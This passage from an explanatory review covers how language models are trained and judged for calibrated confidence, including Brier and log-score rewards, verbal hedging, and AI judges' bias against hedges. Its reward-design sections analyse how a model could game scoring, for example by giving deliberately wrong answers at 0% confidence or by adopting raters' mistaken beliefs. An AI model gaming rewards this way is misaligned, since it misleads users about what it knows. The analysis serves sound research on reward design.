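Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score could also favor deliberately wrong answers. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for giving it, but could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with 0% confidence. A larger bonus for correctness would not fully solve this, because the logarithmic penalty would still outweigh the bonus on hard enough questions. Damani and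 colleagues prove that the method works with proper scoring rules whose penalties are bounded, provided the bonus is large enough.

They tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Discrimination in the table is again the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

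| Training | Accuracy | Discrimination | Calibration error (points) | Calibration error on six other datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 | 21 |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on, but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced the error from 26 points to 10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the gain came from the reward. Merely prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the first kind of question only from 37 points to 34.

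An error of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets is still large. The model's confidence levels on those datasets were also inconsistent. When it gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but removes the incentive to give wrong answers. The model writes its answer first, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training changes only the confidence. The reward is log(q) if the answer was right and log(1 − q) if it was wrong, where q is the confidence converted to a probability and kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that no penalty is infinite.

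On trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 35 points to 2 and raised discrimination from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more, but afterwards it used much more of the scale. On the same test, PPO-M and PPO-C, which correct for a reward model's bias towards high confidence, left calibration errors of 33 and 36 points.

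The improvement carried over to some subjects but not others. After training on trivia, the model's calibration error fell from 45 points to 11 on medical exam questions but went from 28 to 29 on common-sense questions. Both methods have been tested mainly on small models, but their results are the clearest evidence that a model can learn calibrated confidence without any rater judging how it expresses uncertainty.

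### Confidence in words

These rewards require a number, but a developer may want the model to write "likely" instead. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trains a model to do this without an answer key. For each question, the researchers drew ten answers from the model and checked how many contradicted one another. They then added a hedge that matched the level of agreement, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% and "likely" for 55% to 70%, and trained the model on the resulting text.

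Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its wording matched its own consistency, with 0.5 meaning no relationship. The original model scored 0.52 and the trained one 0.78. A numeric version scored 0.81, but an extra output layer produced its number separately, so no hedge had to be converted back into a probability. The comparison therefore does not test a model that writes "70%" in a sentence.

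A model can also be consistent without being calibrated. If it gives the same wrong answer, 80%, to the disease-test question in all ten attempts, this method trains it to express certainty in that answer.

### Questions without a checkable answer

Scoring against the truth works for trivia and mathematics because software can compare an answer with a key. For some other questions, the truth is known only later. A developer with the records of thousands of women called back after a mammogram could compare a model's stated chance of cancer with their diagnoses. If about 7% of the women had cancer, a model that knew only that they had been called back would get a better Brier score by answering 7% than by answering 0% or 40%. Such records are hard to obtain, and they reflect the clinics and patients they came from. Other questions, such as whether someone should leave a secure job, may never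 have an answer that a developer could score.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences could judge answers when there is no answer key, but this would bring back the raters' mistakes. Suppose 60% of raters mark the wrong answer to the disease test question, "80%", as correct, 40% mark the right answer, "7.5%", as correct, and the reward uses a randomly chosen rater's judgment. Under the formula used by Damani and colleagues, the expected reward would be 0.6² = 0.36 for giving the wrong answer with 60% confidence and 0.4² = 0.16 for giving the right one with 40% confidence. The model would therefore learn to give the wrong answer, with its confidence calibrated to the raters' opinions.

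### How AI judges score uncertainty

AI judges can mark answers to almost any question, and unlike most human raters, a capable model can do the calculation for a base-rate problem. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score about 256,000 answers to 64,000 prompts. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained each rating. For honesty, the researchers relied on questions with reference answers so that GPT-4 could check whether an answer's confidence matched its accuracy.

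Cui and colleagues also made the answers differ in how they expressed uncertainty, which older preference datasets seldom did. They prompted the answering model sometimes to use words such as "probably" or admit when it did not know, and sometimes to end with a confidence percentage. But they averaged the four ratings to train a reward model, so an extra point for honesty counts the same as one for helpfulness. If a judge finds hedged answers less helpful, the lower helpfulness score can cancel what those answers gain for honesty.

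*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a later project based on this method, prints the full honesty rubric it gives its AI judge. The table applies the rubric to an answer that makes a single claim that has probability p of being right.

| Answer | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 5 | 1 | 1 + 4p |
| Hedged | 4 | 2 | 2 + 2p |
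| "I don't know" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 3.8 if stated confidently and 3.4 if hedged, while "I don't know" scores 3. At a 30% chance, the figures are 2.2, 2.6 and 3. All three are equal at 50%. Hedging is therefore never the best choice. A model that maximised this score would sound confident whenever it was more likely right than wrong, and otherwise say "I don't know". The rubric handles longer answers better, because an answer with minor mistakes can still get the top score if it specifies exactly where it may be wrong.

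The judge receives only the question and the answer, so it has to supply the correct answer itself. The rubric also classes a stated confidence of 20% or less as low. A judge could misapply that rule to "There is about a 7% chance that it is cancer" and treat a precise statement of risk as a sign of doubt.

### Whether AI judges mark down hedges

The study that found human judges unaffected by hedges mainly tested AI judges, which had the same task as the humans and also received reference answers. The table shows how often five models from 2024 or earlier accepted correct answers written by GPT-4, with and without an added hedge.

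| Judge | Plain answers accepted | Hedged answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges penalised hedges, GPT-4o by 19 points. GPT-4-turbo did not, so the bias is not inevitable, but in direct comparisons it also chose the correct answer less often when only that answer was hedged. Some of the added phrases sound like refusals, which may have affected the judgments. In another test, Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to the stronger model's answers cut this to 22.8%. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that better prompts reduced the bias but did not remove it. The paper did not test numeric confidence. A developer who replaced less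 numerate raters with judges like these could end up with a stronger bias against expressing uncertainty.

### How AI judges read probability words

A judge also has to interpret a word such as "unlikely" before deciding whether the answer is too confident. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave higher numbers. The models put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%.

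A judge's own beliefs can distort its reading further. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gave ten models sentences in which a speaker described a statement with words such as "likely" or "doubtful", and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. When nobody could check the statement, such as a claim that someone's boss has two pets, seven models matched the typical human reading better than individual people did on average.

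When the models had information about whether a statement was true, their own confidence in it affected how they rated the speaker's. The six models that had agreed best with people rated the same expressions an average of 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true, and the gap for "possible" was about 50 points. The difference was much smaller for people. A model judge that wrongly put the chance of disease after a positive test at 80% might therefore mark the correct answer of 7.5% as an error and also rate a "probably" in front of it as less confident than the writer intended.

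Developers could reduce this problem by splitting the judge's task in two. One judge would estimate how confident the wording sounds with the claim replaced by something neutral, as in the sentence about the boss's pets. Another would see the claim without its hedge and mark it right or wrong. A proper scoring rule could then combine the two results.
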